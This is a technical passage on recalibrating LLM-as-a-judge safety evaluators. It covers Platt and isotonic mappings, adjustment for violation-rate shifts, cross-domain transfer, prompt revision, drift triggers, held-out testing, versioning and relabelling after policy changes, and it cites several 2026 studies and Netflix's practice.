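An $a$ below 1 makes the evaluator less confident, and a negative $b$ makes it less likely to report harm. The developer chooses the pair that gives the human labels the highest probability. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.11. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes $b$ at 0. When humans give grades instead of yes/no labels, *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) rescales the grades to between 0 and 1 before fitting.

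Isotonic regression assumes only that harm does not become less likely as the score rises. Suppose reviewers label 50 outputs in each of four score bands and find that, from the lowest band to the highest, 2%, 12%, 8% and 60% are harmful. The fall from 12% to 8% violates the assumption, so the method merges those two bands and assigns both 10%. This leaves the average across all four bands unchanged, and Landesberg and Narayan use this property to keep the estimated overall rate consistent with the labels.

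Isotonic regression can follow a curved relationship that Platt scaling would miss, but it overfits more easily. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares several mappings for the combined scores of groups of evaluators and recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce. Isotonic regression memorised the calibration set when the scores took only a few distinct values, as evaluators' scores often do.

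The right recalibration method depends on how many labels the developer has. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a simple linear correction against a flexible neural network on scores from 1 to 5. With 100 labelled outputs, the linear correction reproduced the spread of human scores better and was equally accurate on individual outputs. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure. Few developers will have 1,500 labels on a new model, so the linear correction is usually the safer choice.

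If an evaluator scores a harmless output as more harmful than a harmful one, neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can reverse their order without additional information. Landesberg and Narayan found that including response length improved the ranking, because evaluators often favour long responses regardless of quality. If the errors are confined to particular kinds of input, the mapping from raw to calibrated scores also has to differ by kind of input. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, adjusting scores by group left smaller errors than a single mapping in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias type.

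### Adjusting for a changed violation rate

A mapping can become wrong when the violation rate changes, even if the evaluator treats harmful and harmless outputs exactly as before. Developers often fit mappings on sets that are half harmful, whereas only a few per cent of a finished model's outputs may be. The adjustment uses odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

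$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds at the new violation rate}}{\text{odds at the old violation rate}}.$$

For example, if the developer fitted the mapping at a violation rate of 50%, the old rate has odds of 1. A new rate of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. An output with an old probability of 0.80 has odds of 4, so its new odds are 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, a probability of about 0.17. The output looked very likely to be harmful but is probably harmless. The old probability would have to be 0.95 for the adjusted probability to reach 50%.

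The adjustment assumes that the scores of harmful outputs have the same distribution on both models, and that the scores of harmless outputs do too, which is the same kind of assumption that Rogan–Gladen requires. The adjustment also requires the new model's violation rate, which the developer is trying to find out.

### Carrying a mapping to a new domain

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a mapping fitted on one kind of task works on another. Thirteen evaluators estimated the probability that each answer was correct, across eight domains including maths, coding and summarisation. Two small models wrote the answers, and automatic rules supplied nearly all the reference labels. The researchers fitted each mapping on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 from another, for 1,176 transfers in total.

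The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The table covers the 448 transfers with the eight main evaluators and the first answer-writing model. Unadjusted scores had an average error of 0.414.

| Mapping | Average change in error | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted on another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
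| Temperature scaling fitted on another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on all the other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

A few labels from the new domain worked better than a mapping borrowed from an old one. But the gains partly reflect how bad the original scores were. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, and the best method in the table reached only about 0.243. The results for four stronger evaluators, whose errors started at 0.299, are more informative. Platt scaling borrowed from an old domain made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels cut the average error by 0.118.

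Sixteen labels will rarely be enough for harm, because a random sample that small will often contain no harmful outputs. A fifth of the Platt mappings fitted on 24 items had an $a$ of almost zero, which gives nearly every output the same probability. This happened even though the mappings were fitted to correct answers, which were far more common than harmful outputs usually are.

Afrin and Shihab also tried estimating the new domain's rate of correct answers from unlabelled scores and adjusting the borrowed mapping to match. This helped in simulations where only that rate changed. On real transfers, it made 49% of cases worse and increased the average error by 0.023, although the interval for that increase included zero. The real changes of domain also altered how the evaluators scored correct and incorrect answers, and a new model generation may do the same.

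Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. Under a rule that accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who changes the mapping should therefore reset the threshold too.

### Why the certificate can only reject

Afrin and Shihab also devised a certificate that shows when a mapping must be unreliable in a new domain. It relies on a simple fact, stated here for harm:

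$$\text{average calibration error} \ge |\,\text{violation rate} - \text{average calibrated probability}\,|.$$

If an evaluator's probabilities average 30% but half of the outputs are harmful, the probabilities must be wrong by at least 20 points on average. The certificate rejects the mapping if this minimum error exceeds the developer's tolerance after allowing for sampling error.

A mapping can produce the right average probability even when the individual probabilities are wrong. Suppose it gives half of the outputs a 25% probability of being harmful and the other half 75%. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are actually harmful, the average probability and the actual harm rate are both 50%, yet every probability is off by 50 points. This mapping would still pass the certificate, so a pass cannot count as approval.

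The certificate also has little power to reject bad mappings. It calculates a minimum error from the difference in accuracy between the two domains, and must allow for sampling error in several estimates. With 16 labels per domain, these allowances add up to more than 2.6 on a scale where the error cannot exceed 1, so the certificate could never reject a mapping. With 1,024 labels per domain, it rejected only 13% of the mappings whose true error was above 10 points. Comparing the average probability directly with the violation rate in the new domain would need a smaller allowance, but this test could not approve a mapping either.

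### Fitting a small model to rubric scores

*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has an evaluator rate each output from 1 to 5 on several qualities, such as accuracy, coherence and safety, in one call instead of giving a single score. A small statistical model, called a calibration head, then learns from human labels how to combine the ratings. It trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor and leaves the evaluator's prompt and weights unchanged.

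The Microsoft researchers say calibration typically requires 100 to 500 labels. They used 80% of each main dataset for training and 20% for testing. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries with human ratings, the rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.74. The typical error fell from 1.46 points to 0.52 with isotonic regression on the overall score alone, and to 0.42 with the calibration head. Most of the reduction in error therefore came from the simpler method, while the extra ratings improved the ranking.

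The best of six types of head raised accuracy from 78% to 86% on MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. Four of the other five did worse than the unadjusted evaluator. Platt scaling left accuracy at 78% but had a higher AUROC than the best head (0.88 against 0.82). Isotonic regression had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

On SummEval, about 250 labels gave a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for all the labels. Kola and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labels recover most of the benefit, but on MT-Bench a fifth of the training data (up to about 420 labels) gave an AUROC of 0.46, which is worse than chance.

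The test closest to safety was hate speech detection. With 100 training labels, the method matched a published system's F1 score of 0.87 on three random draws of the data, but averaged 0.84 over ten draws. On a set of paper reviews, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.93 for the published system, probably because the general ratings missed features specific to reviews. None of the experiments tested whether a head fitted on one target model works on the next, and Kola and colleagues leave transfer between evaluators to future work.

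### Revising the prompt

Rewriting an evaluator's prompt can fix misunderstandings that adjusting its scores cannot. The *PromptOps* system monitors an evaluator's disagreement with human scores and automatically rewrites the evaluator's prompt. The researchers tested it on FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each run, the evaluator received 500 conversation turns, with a human score available immediately after each one. The mix of scores changed abruptly after turn 214, while the evaluator stayed the same.

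The table shows the median error relative to the original prompt on one of the three kinds of stream. One method had a stronger model rewrite the scoring rubric. The other, SIMBA, added rules and worked examples to the prompt.

| Period | Rewritten rubric, GPT-5.4-nano | SIMBA, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 55% lower | 53% lower |
| Just after the change | 78% higher | 29% lower |
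| After the next revision | 106% higher | 47% lower |
| At the end | 36% lower | 52% lower |

The rewritten rubric had adapted to the earlier mix and failed badly on the new one. The next revision had about twice the error of the original prompt. A likely reason is that the system wrote that revision at turn 265 but chose between candidates using turns 96 to 163, all from before the change. A developer should therefore test a revised prompt on current outputs, and keep some older ones to check that it still handles them.

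Every method the researchers carried forward to this test ended with a lower median error than the original prompt, but most did not fully regain their earlier advantage. The best method differed between the two evaluators. The experiment used up to 500 human scores per run, without delays or disputes, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a more careful way to revise prompts at Netflix, using about 900 labelled explanations. Human raters gave a reason whenever they rejected an explanation. A language model then revised the evaluator's criteria based on the evaluator's wrong verdicts and the cases where it rejected an explanation for the wrong reason. Where the original criteria left room for improvement, this method generally caught more bad explanations across eight random splits of the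 data than using wrong verdicts alone. On one criterion, the method also rejected more good explanations, which Netflix accepts because the system can rewrite them.

Retraining is the last resort. It can teach an evaluator to recognise unfamiliar outputs, but the experiments that showed this with newer maths responses used about 70,000 response pairs. It also requires access to the evaluator's weights or a provider that offers training.

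### What should trigger recalibration?

A fixed schedule is simple, but it can leave a faulty evaluator in use until the next recalibration. *PromptOps* compared a schedule with a trigger that revised the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns became too large. The most responsive trigger, which used the last 20 turns, had an overall error of 0.47 with rewritten rubrics, against 0.53 for the schedule. With another method, the errors were 0.49 and 0.59, although the main results table gives the schedule's error as 0.55. This trigger also revised the prompt most often. If 6% of outputs are harmful, 20 random outputs would contain about one violation, so a trigger using so few would mostly react to noise.

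An anchor alarm needs no new labels but misses errors that appear only on new outputs. The weekly sample of about 300 explanations at Netflix can reveal them. At least three raters review each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. Netflix then scores the evaluator and each rater against that label, and raises an alert if

$$\text{evaluator's score} < \text{raters' average} - 2\times\text{standard deviation between raters}.$$

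For example, if the raters average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the evaluator must score at least 0.84, two standard deviations below their average. In a week of harder cases, the raters might average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which lowers the minimum to 0.75. This avoids penalizing the evaluator for cases that people also find difficult. But vague guidelines or a careless rater would also increase the standard deviation, which could hide a real decline in the evaluator's performance. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also very uncertain.

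No alert occurred during the five-week online test, so the study does not show how well the trigger works when an evaluator drifts. A random sample may also contain too few harmful outputs for a safety developer to measure sensitivity precisely. At a violation rate of 6%, 300 random outputs would contain about 18 harmful ones, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 only to within about 14 percentage points. Netflix samples separately from explanations that its evaluator accepted, sent back for revision or rejected. A safety developer could similarly sample more of the flagged outputs.

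The developer should probably check the evaluator against new labels whenever the target model, the evaluator or the policy changes, and label a small sample regularly in between. After an anchor alarm, the developer should label more examples rather than revise the evaluator automatically, because the right remedy depends on what has gone wrong.

### Testing the result on separate labels

An evaluator looks better than it is when tested on the labels used to fit it, because fitting adapts to those labels' quirks. If a developer tries 20 prompts on 100 labelled outputs, and each prompt truly agrees with reviewers 90% of the time, the best one will appear to agree about 95% of the time, provided the prompts' mistakes are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab measured a similar effect. The correlation between the accuracy gap and how much Platt scaling helped or harmed was 0.44 when the two were calculated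 from some of the same labels, but 0.25 when they were calculated from separate ones.

The simplest safeguard is to set some labels aside before fitting. With 300 labels, a developer might fit a mapping on 100 and test it on the other 200. If the developer then freezes the mapping, the 200 can also serve as the calibration set for estimating the violation rate, provided they come from a random sample or are weighted correctly. All outputs from one prompt or conversation should go on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would make the test too easy.

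Cross-validation uses scarce labels more efficiently. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic regressions to 330 scores from medical experts. The researchers divided the data into five parts, tested a mapping on each part after fitting it to the other four, then fitted the final mapping to all the data. The average of the final scores matched the experts' average exactly, but isotonic regression guarantees this on the data used for fitting, so the match is not evidence of accuracy.

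Even a match with human ratings on separate data can be misleading. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared evaluators' scores with workers' ratings. Isotonic regression reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less in cross-validation, but a constant that ignored the evaluator did about as well. The test should therefore include a measure on which a constant cannot do well, such as sensitivity and specificity together.

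### Version numbers and overlap runs

Every recalibration creates a new evaluator, even if it changes only the threshold. In the threshold example, Model B's raw rate fell from 17.0% to 9.8% although the model had not changed.

Each score should carry an evaluator version number that identifies the model weights, prompt, mapping, threshold and human policy. Before switching versions, the developer should run both on the same outputs from the old and new target models. This shows the effect of the change and provides the data for equating the two versions' scores. Keeping the old version also lets the developer go back to it. Netflix requires a person to approve each revised set of criteria and keeps the previous set in case the new one fails.

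### When the human standard changes

If the developer changes its definition of harm, reviewers should relabel every anchor the new policy could affect before anyone uses the anchors to judge the evaluator. They should also relabel some anchors the policy should not affect, and do all of this without seeing the old labels. Changes in the second group would suggest that the reviewers have become stricter or more lenient. The developer should keep both sets of labels, each with its policy version, and calculate a new baseline for the drift alarm.

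Anchors also need replacing when they leak or no longer resemble current outputs. Replacing a few at a time is safer than replacing them all at once. If the same evaluator version scores both the outgoing and incoming anchors, the developer can tell a change in the anchors from a change in the evaluator.

The evaluator's instructions should change at the same time as the reviewers'. Netflix derives both from one set of guidelines and re-tunes the evaluator after each revision. New instructions may not be enough, because safety evaluators often keep applying the definition of harm they learned in training. The developer still has to check the evaluator against labels made under the new policy.

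Restating an old result under a new policy requires new labels on the old model's outputs. Suppose the developer broadens its policy, and reviewers relabel 200 random outputs from Model A. Six change from harmless to harmful and one changes the other way, a net rise of 2.5 points. Model A's violation rate therefore rises from 10% under the old policy to about 12.5% under the new one. The margin of error on the change is 2.6 points, compared with about 6.2 if reviewers had labelled a separate sample under each policy. If the new policy affects only one harm category, reviewers can relabel that category alone.

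The developer can then publish both figures for Model A, each with its policy version, and compare Model B with the 12.5%.
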